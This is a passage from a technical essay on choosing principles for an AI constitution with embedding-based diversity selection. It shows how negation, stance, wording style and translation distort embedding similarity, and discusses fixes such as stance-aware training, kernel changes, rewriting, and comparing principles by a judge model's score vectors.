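No answer to a question about euthanasia can follow both G and N. But N contains every word of G and adds only two, so an embedding model is likely to place them close together. If their cosine is 0.9, the pair scores 0.19, the same as "be honest" and "tell the truth". Once one is on the list, the algorithm treats the other as a duplicate and will choose almost any sentence on a new subject over it. The formula favours neither side, so which one survives depends on small differences in their cosines with other principles,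 or on the order of the file. Nobody reading the finished list could tell that people had disagreed.

Other selection methods have the same problem. K-means would probably put G and N in one cluster, and the developer keeps only one sentence from each cluster. Suppose 60 people submit G and 40 submit N. Under facility location, a list containing only G scores 60 + 40 × 0.9 = 96 out of a possible 100, so the 40 people count as almost fully represented even though G opposes the principle they submitted.

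### How close opposites are

The assumed cosine of 0.9 is probably too low. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation in nine widely used embedding models. The cosines ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, so the pair's squared area is between 0.06 and 0.14. In eight of the nine models, the negation was closer to the original than a paraphrase was.

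In 99.27% of cases across a large collection of sentences, a sentence was closer to its negation than to one that people had rated as dissimilar. Cao attributes this to what the models learn to measure. The usual similarity scale gives the lowest score only to sentences on different topics, so two sentences on the same topic count as somewhat similar even if they contradict each other.

Opposed sentences can be even closer in embedding space when they are long. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. Opposites without the word "not" can also be close. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.81 between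 "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax", but 0.78 between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

High cosines between opposed sentences would matter less if sentences that agree always had higher ones. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this on 11 surveys and online debates in which people wrote their views and rated other statements. They measured how often a person's own text was closer to a statement the person preferred than to one they liked less, where guessing would score 50%.

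For a harder test, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in similar words, which produced 875 cases. They then trained the embedding models on artificial examples of the same kind about other political and social issues, and repeated both tests.

| Embedding model | Real ratings | Rewritten texts | Real ratings, after training | Rewritten texts, after training |
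|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Before training, BGE-large placed the opposite opinion closer about 94% of the time. All four models did better than guessing on real ratings, so distance carries some information about what people would accept. Blair and colleagues argue that this information comes almost entirely from wording, because people who agree often use the same words. A developer who checked an embedding only on ordinary data could therefore overestimate how well it would handle G and N.

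### Searching for arguments on one side

In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested whether embedding models do better when told which side to look for. They gave three models an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. Each model embedded the instruction and claim together, and the search returned the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to that embedding. If a claim had four arguments on the requested side, the researchers checked the top four results.

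They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on examples that paired a correct argument with one from the opposite side of the same claim. The table gives the share of results with the wrong stance on held-out data. It also gives the share of off-topic results, which have the requested stance but concern a different claim, on a second set of arguments, which GPT-5 wrote.

| Embedding model | Wrong stance, before | Wrong stance, after | Off topic, before | Off topic, after |
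|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 38.1% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructor-XL | 45.9% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

The claims had about as many arguments for as against, so a model that ignored the instruction would return arguments on the wrong side about half the time. Before fine-tuning, 40% of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's on-topic results were on the wrong side, compared with 46% and 48% for the other two models. Deleting the words that specified the stance hardly changed Qwen's cosine similarities.

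Fine-tuning largely fixed the stance errors but made the models worse at matching the subject, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. They reduced it by adding off-topic arguments to the training examples, along with artificial arguments that expressed the opposite stance in similar words. On another dataset, this cut Qwen's off-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8%. The two smaller models lost much of their accuracy on stance after the rebalanced training, so size seems to help a model represent both stance and subject.

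Adding a reranker, a model that reads the request and an argument together and reorders the results, barely helped the original Qwen model, lowering its rate of wrong-stance results from 39.7% to 38.5%. The reranker raised the fine-tuned model's rate from 2% to 35.3%.

Sparacino and colleagues studied retrieval under an instruction, which is different from measuring the similarity of two principles. Volume selection doesn't involve a request for a particular side, so the 39.7% isn't an estimate of how often it would drop an opposed principle. The search task may be easier in one respect, because opposing arguments in the dataset shared only about 9% of their combined vocabulary, while G and N share seven of nine words, or 78%.

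### What training for stance costs

A little arithmetic shows why stance and topic compete. Suppose G and N share everything except their stance, and that the stance part of each vector is at right angles to the rest and points in opposite directions for the two sentences. If stance makes up a share s of each vector's squared length, then

cos(G, N) = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

A cosine of 0.9 means that stance accounts for only 5% of the squared length. Stance would have to account for half of it for G and N to be at right angles.

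That matters because the directions for stance seem to overlap across subjects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of a model that matches images with captions. Adding "not" shifted a vector by 31% of its length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 if both vectors are equally long. The average cosine between the shifts for different concepts was 0.62, so "not" moved their vectors in broadly the same direction. The vectors contained information about negation, but it had little effect on the cosine.

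Separating opposed principles by stance also makes unrelated principles look more alike when they share a stance. In the extreme case, a single direction encodes whether a principle is for or against something. Suppose two unrelated principles are both in favour, and their cosine is 0.2 when stance is left out. If stance makes up half of each embedding's squared length, their cosine rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6.

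Truong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained an embedding model on negated and hedged sentences. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the average score on four tests of negation rose from 32.1 to 54.2. But the score for clustering texts by subject fell from 43.7 to 36.9. Cao instead gives more weight to the dimensions of an existing embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases, and uses the new weights only for tasks in which negation matters. This leaves the original embedding intact, but it doesn't settle which version a developer should use for a pool in which both subject and stance matter.

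Another approach is to train on arguments about disputed claims, as Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) did in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*. According to tomaarsen's *Update safetensors keys; update README usage*, the resulting model gives the two sentences in that title a cosine of 0.57, and gives "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I like pineapple on pizza" a cosine of 0.97. An opposed pair with a cosine of 0.57 has a squared area of 0.67, so both sides would have a reasonable chance of making the list.

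However, in the tests by Blair and colleagues, this model predicted real ratings correctly only 58.5% of the time, against 57.8% for the model it was based on. On a survey about personalising chatbots, the dataset closest to principles for AI, it scored 36.4%, well below chance. Blair and colleagues' own training raised sentence-T5-XL's average score over all 11 datasets but lowered its score on that survey from 69.7% to 65.9%.

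Volume selection also depends on the size of each cosine, so correct rankings aren't enough. One participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Before training, a rewrite with the opposite view had a cosine of 0.87 with the original, and a rewrite with the same view had 0.82. After training, the cosines were 0.79 and 0.81. The order is now right, but the squared areas are 0.38 and 0.34, so the determinant would be almost the same for disagreement as for agreement.

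In the same study, Blair and colleagues had more success when they used participants' ratings to learn a projection for each topic, a formula that reduces an embedding to a shorter vector. After projection, the cosine in the religion example was −0.74 for the opposite view and 0.99 for the same view. Accuracy on real ratings reached an average of 77.6% across the datasets.

A developer would need votes to do this, and a separate projection for each topic wouldn't put a mixed pool of principles in one space. The projected vectors also had only 20 dimensions, so any list of more than 20 principles has zero volume.

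### Why determinants ignore opposition

Even a perfect embedding of stance wouldn't solve the problem, because the determinant squares the cosine, so cosines of −0.9 and 0.9 both score 0.19. Two nearly opposite vectors lie almost along one line, so the parallelogram they span is as thin as if they pointed in nearly the same direction.

Reversing one vector leaves the determinant of the matrix of cosines unchanged for lists of any length. The reversal multiplies the vector's row and column by −1, and each multiplication changes the sign of the determinant, so the two cancel. The vector's diagonal entry changes sign twice and so stays the same, which means the result still holds after adding the identity matrix. Reversing a vector therefore doesn't change the coding rate either.

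*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) records disagreement by listing the concepts in a debate and coding each argument as 1, 0 or −1 on each concept, for in favour, neutral or against. Two arguments that take opposite sides on every concept they address have a cosine of −1. A determinant gives that pair a score of zero, the same score it gives two identical arguments.

The determinant for two opposed principles is largest when their embeddings are at right angles. In *STANCY*, Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) trained a model to classify arguments as for or against a claim, and penalised any cosine above zero between a claim and an opposing argument. An embedding that brought this cosine to exactly zero would give an opposed pair a score of 1, more than the 0.96 for an unrelated pair with a cosine of 0.2. Whether volume selection keeps both sides therefore depends on where the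 embedding's designers put opposites.

A different similarity score, or kernel, can restore the sign. One option is

k(u, v) = exp(−(1 − cos(u, v)))

For vectors of length 1, this equals exp(−½ ‖u − v‖²), the Gaussian kernel. It falls steadily as two vectors move apart and is smallest when they are opposite. A DPP can use it in place of the cosine, which makes the score of a pair 1 − k².

| Pair | Cosine | Score with cosine | Score with Gaussian kernel |
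|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, ordinary embedding (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Love and hate pineapple on pizza | 0.573 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Opposed, *STANCY* training target | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Opposed, projection learned from votes | −0.74 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Opposed, strong stance embedding (assumed) | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The Gaussian kernel doesn't help with an ordinary embedding, because G and N are still close together. With an embedding that makes them opposites, the kernel favors selecting both. Suppose a list has room for two principles and the pool contains G, N and "protect personal data", which has a cosine of 0.2 with G and −0.2 with N. The pair G and N scores 0.98 for diversity, compared with 0.91 for N and personal data and 0.80 for G and personal data. G and N are therefore selected, and the list contains both sides of one dispute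 and nothing about privacy.

Making the kernel narrower reduces this preference but makes principles that repeat each other more likely to be selected. With exp(−5(1 − cos)), opposed and unrelated pairs both score almost exactly 1, but the score for "be honest" and "tell the truth" rises from 0.18 to 0.63.

A developer could also measure topic and stance separately. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *TATA*, trained one embedding to group passages by topic and another to group them by stance, whatever the topic. Multiplying a topic similarity by a stance similarity would let the developer choose how much opposing stances reduce the similarity of two principles on the same topic. The stance embedding alone would be useless for selection because it is meant to group together all passages that favour something, whatever they favour.

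### When a list should contain both sides

Both sides belong on a list that people will debate or vote on. If volume selection has removed N, participants can vote against G, but that doesn't show what they want instead. Some may want the model to stay silent, and others may want it to give an opinion only when a user asks. Blair and colleagues suggest using their embeddings for this kind of work, such as choosing which comments to show participants and identifying missing viewpoints.

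The most extreme opposites may not be the best choice. Blair and colleagues cite research that found discussion was best when a group disagreed moderately. The Gaussian kernel favours greater opposition and doesn't account for how much support a principle has. If one person submits "lie to users" as a joke, a good stance embedding would place it opposite "be honest", and the kernel would favour it because of that distance. Voters can reject such a sentence, so on a ballot the main harm is a wasted place.

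A list that a model must follow shouldn't contain both G and N. If each principle gets one vote on which of two answers is better, G's vote goes to the answer with an opinion and N's goes to the one without. The votes cancel, so the result is the same as if the list had neither principle, but each comparison requires two more judgements. If training instead draws one principle at random for each comparison, some examples teach the model to give opinions and others teach it to withhold them.

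If volume selection removes one side, the list becomes consistent, but only by accident. It may also remove a compromise. "Give your own opinion on moral questions only when the user asks for it" might suit both sides, but it shares most of its words with G and N, so volume selection would probably discard it as another duplicate. Blair and colleagues also warn against basing binding decisions on their embeddings, and choosing the rules a model has to follow is close to a binding decision.

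Principles can be in tension without contradicting each other, as "be concise" and "explain your reasoning" are. One answer can do reasonably well on both, and most people would want a model to balance them. Removing every pair that ever conflicts would leave a very bland constitution.

### Checking pairs for contradiction

A developer could ask a language model whether two principles contradict each other. Checking every pair in a list of 30 takes 435 comparisons, or about $10 at the 2.3 cents per judgement reported in *Autorubric*. Checking only the finished list can miss disputes, because volume selection may already have removed one side. The list of G and personal data would pass, and the developer would never learn about N.

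The check therefore has to cover the pool. A thousand principles form 499,500 pairs, and checking them all at the same price would cost about $11,500. Comparing each principle only with its 20 nearest neighbours would cost at most $460. The weakness of ordinary embeddings helps here, because they tend to place opposed principles in similar words among each other's nearest neighbours. This cheaper check could still miss contradictions in very different words.

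Researchers have also tried to find contradictions with embeddings alone. *SparseCL* (2024) supplements cosine similarity with a measure of how concentrated the difference between two embeddings is in a few dimensions. With ordinary embeddings, this measure was about 0.21 for contradictions, paraphrases and random pairs alike. After special training, it was 0.63 for contradictions and 0.28 for paraphrases. This method would use little compute to shortlist pairs for a language model to read.

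Language models are better suited than embedding models to the final judgement of whether two principles are opposed. *ArguAgent* (2026), a system for grouping students for classroom discussions, first used an OpenAI embedding model to sort the students' claims. The embedding model failed to separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape", and a language model was more reliable. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), language models matched expanded opinions to the short originals and rarely confused the two sides of a debate. Most of their mistakes were between similar opinions on the same side.

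Small models can still misinterpret negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model got 88.7% of affirmative prompts right but only 64.0% of negated ones. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether seven small open models could tell if one statement followed from another or contradicted it. Three scored above 85% on every test, but the other four scored below 60% when the statements described different events. A model with that weakness might wrongly report that principles about different things contradict each other. The best current models are much stronger, but a developer who picks a small one to save money should first test it on pairs with known answers.

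Even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms, because few pairs really conflict. If 100 of 20,000 pairs are contradictory and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it finds 95 real contradictions and reports 995 false ones. The flagged pairs are few enough to recheck with a stronger model. That model would also have to interpret negative words correctly, since they don't always mean opposition. Popat and colleagues cite the sentence "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be", which supports the claim that chess belongs in the Olympics. Likewise, "do not hide your opinion on moral questions" supports G.

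A developer who finds that two principles contradict each other can treat them as rival answers to one question, though finding the contradiction doesn't resolve it. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) uses a language model to do something similar with company reviews. The model checks a topic for clearly opposed views, splits the topic where it finds them, and explains why.

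For principles, the developer could group rival answers to the same question and treat each group as one item in the selection. Volume selection would then choose which questions to include, and people would choose among the answers. An embedding that ignores stance is good enough for selecting questions.

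## One value in many wordings

The opposite error can also occur when two people ask for the same thing in such different words that the embeddings of their sentences are far apart. Volume selection then lists the same value several times.

Take privacy, which people discuss in many settings. Suppose a pool contains these five sentences:

- "protect personal data"
- "the system shall not disclose personally identifiable information to third parties without consent"
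- "don't repeat what I told you about my divorce"
- "a health chatbot must never show an employer a patient's test results"
- "respeta la vida privada de la gente", Spanish for "respect people's private lives"

The pool also contains "be honest", "be polite", "treat people fairly" and "explain your reasoning". The list has room for five principles, so most people would choose one sentence for each of the five values.

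Suppose, for illustration, that any two of the short English commands have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they are alike in length and grammar. The other four wordings of privacy have a similarity of 0.5 with one another and with "protect personal data", and 0.3 with the commands on other subjects.

| List | Squared volume |
|---|---|
| Four longer or Spanish wordings of privacy, and "be honest" | 0.268 |
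| Three of those wordings, "be honest" and "be polite" | 0.266 |
| The five short commands, one for each value | 0.087 |

The list with the greatest volume has four sentences about privacy and one about something else. It leaves out "protect personal data", the wording a developer would probably want most. Greedy selection produces the same list if it starts with "be honest".

These sentences don't mean exactly the same thing. The one about test results is narrower than the others, and a concrete case can help a judge model apply a rule. But few developers would give up politeness, fairness and explanation for three more sentences about privacy. With this method, the number of places a value gets depends on how many ways people word it. Privacy can get more places than honesty because lawyers, patients and divorced people all talk about privacy differently, while nearly everyone who wants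 honesty asks for it in the same few words.

The 0.6 is higher than the 0.2 in the running example, but real embeddings often give unrelated sentences a high cosine. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) report in *semanticfa* that Qwen3-Embedding-8B gives personality-questionnaire items about different traits an average cosine of 0.57. The example also assumes that a change of wording can move a sentence's embedding further than a change of subject, which is harder to establish.

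### How far wording moves an embedding

Length and style can greatly affect embedding similarity. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared each of 8,327 passages with two versions written by a language model. One version kept the facts but changed the style, and was usually much longer. The other changed a fact, such as magnesium to beryllium, but kept almost every word. With a small embedding model, F2LLM-v2-80M, the average cosine with the original was 0.83 for the restyled version and 0.99 for the version with the wrong fact, which was closer to the original in 99.6% of cases.

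At those averages, the squared area is 0.32 for the original and the restyled version, and 0.016 for the original and the altered copy. A volume selector would therefore score the new style as about twenty times as novel as the new fact. The difference between the two cosines also grew from 0.12 for the rewrites that expanded the text least to 0.22 for those that expanded it most. The passages averaged 116 words before rewriting and 574 after. Most principles are much shorter, so the exact figures may not carry over.

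Another of Adeola's tests is more encouraging. In a collection of the same texts in many styles, the average cosine between two versions of a text was 0.79, yet a restyled text was closer to its original than a text with different content was 99.9% of the time. But the text with different content was also in a different style. The harder case for volume selection is two different values in the same style, like "be honest" and "protect personal data". *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found in both French and English that varying the style spreads embeddings out even when the topic stays the same.

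Translation can move a sentence's embedding even further. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual content moderation project, measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of English sentences and their machine translations.

| Embedding model | Tamil | Malay | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.739 | 0.849 | 0.759 |
| embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.696 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
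| bge-m3 | 0.641 | 0.797 | 0.692 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.351 | 0.645 | 0.661 |

A sentence and its Tamil translation, with a cosine of 0.351, have a squared area of 0.88, close to the 0.96 for honesty and personal data in the running example. Selection from a multilingual pool could therefore fill several places with translations of one principle. General benchmark scores don't reliably show which models avoid this. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed Malay and Tamil translations farther from the English than two of the models in the table did, yet it gave the best results on the project's moderation tests.

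Even one shared common word can raise the cosine between two sentences. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan give the example of "I often feel blue", an item from a depression scale. Its cosine was 0.28 with another depression item, "I feel that my life lacks direction", and 0.26 with "I often forget to put things back in their proper place", which measures orderliness. The shared "often" almost made up for the difference in subject. Principles are full of words like this, such as "always", "never" and "avoid".

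### Do similar sentences get similar answers?

Questionnaire answers can show whether text similarity captures anything beyond wording. Thousands of people have rated how much they agree with each item, so researchers can check whether items with similar embeddings also get similar answers.

This comes closer to testing value content than the similarity ratings researchers normally use to assess embeddings. Those ratings tend to be higher for statements that share a topic, whereas a correlation between answers depends on whether the same people accept or reject both statements. If "protect personal data" and the sentence about the divorce express one value, people who feel strongly about the first should tend to feel strongly about the second, even if the wording is very different. If two statements oppose each other, the correlation should be negative.

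Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, proposed a semantic theory of survey response, in which much of the pattern in people's answers follows from what the items mean. They measured the items' similarity in meaning with two methods that predate modern embeddings, one based on the contexts in which words appear in newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other on a lexical database. These similarities explained 47% to 79% of the variation in the correlations between items in three workplace surveys with 255 to 1,649 respondents, but 0.4% in a personality test taken by 5,332 students.

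Arnulf and colleagues had expected this failure, because some personality tests deliberately avoid near-synonyms and sample each trait through a wide range of statements. The privacy example above is similar. Their methods did well on surveys that used similar wording for similar ideas, and badly where the statements about one trait varied widely.

Modern embeddings do better on personality questionnaires. Yanitski and Westbury compared the cosines between 50 personality items with the answers of 874,434 people and found a correlation of 0.46. For each questionnaire item, *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* identified the other item whose answers correlated most with it. That item was among the three most similar to the first in 82% of cases on a personality questionnaire and 95% on one about depression, anxiety and stress. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* reports a rank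 correlation of 0.57 between cosines and answers for 58 items.

Hommel and Arslan trained an embedding model specifically for the task. Starting from all-mpnet-base-v2, they built SurveyBot3000 in two steps:

1. They trained the model on about 570,000 pairs of sentences, giving contradictory pairs a negative target similarity.
2. They trained it further on 74,339 pairs of questionnaire items, with the correlation between people's answers as the target.

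They then tested it on 246 items it had not seen in training, using answers from 387 people. Its predictions for pairs of items correlated with the real values at 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the original model. For whole scales, which average several items on one trait, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.50. Averaging probably cancels some of the incidental effects of wording. A developer could try the same with principles by writing several paraphrases of each and averaging their embeddings.

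The researchers also preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They later relaxed their rules for excluding careless respondents. The original rules would have left only 136 people, but the result for pairs of items hardly changed under different rules.

### Reverse-worded items and attitudes

Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, such as "I don't talk a lot" on a scale for extraversion. People who agree with that item tend to disagree with "I am the life of the party", so the answers correlate negatively, but ordinary cosines rarely fall below zero. Arnulf and colleagues had the same problem with their older methods. They used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs should be negative, and correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations in their largest workplace survey. The 79% in that survey therefore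 depends partly on human knowledge about the signs.

Before training, Hommel and Arslan's model gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". Training helped, but the resulting model, SurveyBot3000, still predicted positive correlations for 67% of pairs when only 59% were positive. Correcting every sign by hand would have raised the accuracy for pairs of items by 0.11. With the newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Yanitski and Westbury found an average cosine of 0.58 between opposed items on the same trait, almost the same as the 0.57 between items on different traits. In their tests, reversing the vectors of reverse-worded items did not improve the match with people's unadjusted answers. It wouldn't help volume selection either, because it leaves the determinant unchanged.

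Principles for AI are more like statements of attitude than descriptions of personality, and the evidence on attitudes is weaker. SurveyBot3000's predictions correlated with the real values at 0.75 for items about work but only 0.34 for attitude items. Hommel and Arslan point out that answers to attitude items also correlate less strongly with each other, which leaves less for a model to predict. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans about 64 statements on public issues and embedded the statements with text-embedding-3-large. The cosine similarity between two statements correlated at 0.33 with how strongly the answers to them were associated, whether positively or negatively.

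Some of their findings also show that correlated answers don't always reflect shared value content. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change tended to think that more guns were bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. The two statements differ in meaning but go together because of political ideology, and a constitution might need both. If an embedding reproduced that correlation as a cosine, the pair would have a squared area of 0.66, so volume selection would count them as partly redundant. Correlations also reveal little about principles that nearly everyone supports, because there is hardly any disagreement to correlate.

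The best results for values come from Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They embedded the 57 items of a questionnaire covering 19 values, including security, humility and independence of thought, and compared the embeddings with answers pooled from 49 countries. After they subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each item's embedding, the relations between the 19 values in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those in the human data. Values that people rarely hold together, such as conformity and self-direction, were also roughly opposite each other in the embeddings.

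This is good evidence that embeddings can capture differences between values, but experts wrote the items to a pattern, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time". A public pool has no such pattern. Each value also had three items, so the 0.74 is partly due to averaging.

*What are we really measuring?* raises a more basic objection to all the questionnaire evidence. It argues that answers may reflect the wording of the items more than the psychological traits they are supposed to measure. If people agree with two items partly because the sentences sound alike, a match between embeddings and answers is weaker evidence about values. This objection applies less to pairs that share few words, which is one reason to test embeddings on deliberately varied wordings.

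### Rewriting everything in one form

If varied wording causes the trouble, the obvious fix is to remove the variation before embedding the pool. A language model could translate every candidate into English and rewrite it in one form, such as "Choose the response that protects people's personal information."

In the opening example, suppose that rewriting raises the cosine between any two wordings of privacy to 0.9, while any two principles on different subjects have a cosine of 0.6. The list with four sentences about privacy then scores 0.002 and the list with five different values still scores 0.087, so the selector now picks the second list, as most people would.

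Psychologists have tried a limited version of this repair. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used a language model to turn reverse-worded items into positive ones, because words like "not" and "never" might separate items that measure the same trait. Yanitski and Westbury describe two studies that did this before using embeddings to shorten questionnaires. One produced a 30-item personality test that performed about as well as short tests built from people's answers. The other removed about 60% of the items from three questionnaires while keeping their structure, although the expected five traits fitted one of the shortened versions only moderately well. These results are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

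The template has to preserve what each principle requires, so a developer can't copy the psychologists' instructions unchanged. Those instructions turn "I don't talk a lot" into "I talk a lot", which is harmless in a questionnaire because both items measure talkativeness. Applied to principles, they would turn "do not give your own opinion on moral questions" into its opposite.

Rewriting can also remove details that matter. A model might reduce the sentence about test results to "protect personal data" and omit the employer, who was the reason for writing it. One safeguard is to use the rewritten sentences only to measure distance and to list the selected principles in their original wording. People should still check a sample of the rewrites, since an error there would make two different principles look identical.

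A uniform grammatical form may not be enough. Hommel and Arslan found that their model was less accurate on items that didn't refer to the respondent, but rephrasing those items in the first person didn't improve accuracy. The items also differed in length, complexity and subject, any of which could have caused the lower accuracy.

A developer can also remove some of the variation by arithmetic. Subtracting the average embedding, as Pellert and colleagues did, removes what all the sentences share, including the words of a template. On a personality questionnaire, this widened the range of correlations between items from 0.23 to 0.92 with their best model. It doesn't remove a style that only some of the sentences have. For that, a developer could subtract from each sentence's embedding the average for its language or register. Pellert and colleagues suggest something similar for reverse-worded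 items but haven't tested it. The method assumes that each group of sentences covers the same mix of values. If most of the legal sentences in a pool concern privacy, subtracting their average also removes much of what makes them about privacy.

Splitting each embedding into a content part and a style part has worked less well. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. One attempt to change only the style of a headline about West Australians boasting of their abundant lettuce also changed its content, producing "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

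### Embeddings made for values

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, so a developer could ask for similarity in values. There is little evidence that this works. Pellert and colleagues gave the questionnaire's instructions to the models that accept a prompt. Their best model was one of these, but another was no better on average at grouping the items for each value than a model without a prompt. They did not report results for the same model with and without the instructions. When Sparacino and colleagues asked embedding models to attend to stance, the models often returned arguments for the wrong side. This is a reason to test any such instruction before trusting it.

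Training an embedding gives more control over what it represents. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) built UniVaR, an embedding meant to represent the values in language models' answers. They wrote 4,296 questions about 87 human values, paraphrased each one four times and put them to several language models in up to 25 languages. They then translated the questions and answers into English so that the embedding could not rely on the original language. Training moved answers closer together if the same model had given them in the same original language.

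The researchers tested UniVaR by checking whether an answer's nearest neighbours identified which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced it. UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best ordinary embedding and 0.8% for guessing. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions unrelated to values, such as requests for code, which suggests that it had learned more than each model's writing style. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings, the gap narrowed to 18.7% against 11.8%. The ordinary embeddings therefore contained some of the same information, but it had little effect on the distances between answers.

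UniVaR is probably the wrong tool for choosing principles. If a model answers one question about privacy and another about honesty in the same language, training pulls the two answers together because they come from the same source. Volume selection instead needs principles about privacy to be close to each other, whoever wrote them, and far from principles about honesty. Cahyawijaya and colleagues did not test whether UniVaR groups different wordings of one principle.

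Adeola's training was closer to what is needed because it rewarded the model for placing restyled texts near their originals. The average cosine with the original rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for restyled versions and fell from 0.99 to 0.95 for versions with a wrong fact. The version with a wrong fact was still closer to the original in about 71% of cases. Training also brought other texts closer together, including contradictory sentences in a standard test, whose average cosine rose from 0.30 to 0.80. The model also became worse at finding all the versions of a text in a large collection. A volume selector using the trained model would be less likely to fill a list with paraphrases but more likely to miss real differences.

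SurveyBot3000 has the strongest evidence, because it was trained on people's answers and tested on new items. An equivalent for principles would need many people to rate many principles, including several wordings of each. A developer with fewer resources can at least check an embedding before relying on it. A language model could rewrite 100 principles from the pool in five styles, and people could confirm that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. The developer would then count how often a principle's nearest neighbour is one of its own rewrites and how often it is a different principle in the same style.

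## Choosing principles by the judgements they produce

A developer can also compare principles by the judgements a judge model makes when applying them, rather than by their wording. Suppose the judge reads 100 pairs of answers and decides which answer in each pair is better under each principle. For each principle, the developer records 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 if the principle doesn't apply. These 100 numbers are the principle's score vector. If the judge picks the same answer under "be honest" and "tell the truth" in 95 pairs and different answers in the other five, the cosine between the two score vectors is (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9. Volume selection then works as before, with these cosines in place of those between embeddings.

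Wording matters much less when principles are compared by the judgements they produce. "Protect personal data" and the Spanish sentence about private lives share no words, but a judge that reads both languages should usually pick the same answers under each. Score vectors also show when two principles conflict. "Give your own opinion on moral questions" and its negation favour different answers whenever only one answer contains an opinion, so the cosine between their score vectors is close to −1. The determinant squares the cosine, so it still treats the pair as duplicates, but a developer can look at the sign. Once the votes have been collected, checking all 499,500 pairs in a pool of 1,000 principles for strongly negative cosines takes only arithmetic.

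### Ten rules out of fifty

Li and colleagues tried this in 2024, and the AAAI conference later published the study as *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Their rules were for choosing texts to train a language model on, not for how a chatbot should behave, but they also had to cut a repetitive pool to a short list. They did it in five steps:

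1. GPT-4 writes 50 rules for a task, such as "express opinions rather than just stating facts" for film reviews.
2. A small model, Llama 3 8B, rates 10,000 texts from 0 to 1 under each rule. The 10,000 ratings for a rule are its score vector.
3. A DPP draws ten rules with dissimilar score vectors.
4. The small model rates all one million texts in the collection under those ten rules, and each text gets its average rating.
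5. The researchers draw 20,000 texts, with a higher chance for those with higher averages, and train a model on them.

They considered representing the rules by the meaning of their text but decided against it, because a fixed representation selects the same rules for every task. Two rules can be closely related on one kind of data and unrelated on another. In forum posts, for example, careless writers may break both a rule about spelling and one about coherence. In scanned books, the spelling mistakes come from the scanner, so the two ratings may be only weakly related.

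The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on tests in four subjects. The models were Pythia-1B for film reviews and medicine, and Llama 3 8B for mathematics and code.

| Rules used to rate the texts | Film reviews | Medicine | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on selected texts | 44.5 | 26.2 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
| No rules, one overall rating | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
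| All 50 rules | 51.0 | 29.6 | 38.5 | 45.8 |
| Ten rules that GPT-4 wrote to be uncorrelated | 50.9 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| Ten of the 50 at random | 51.7 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
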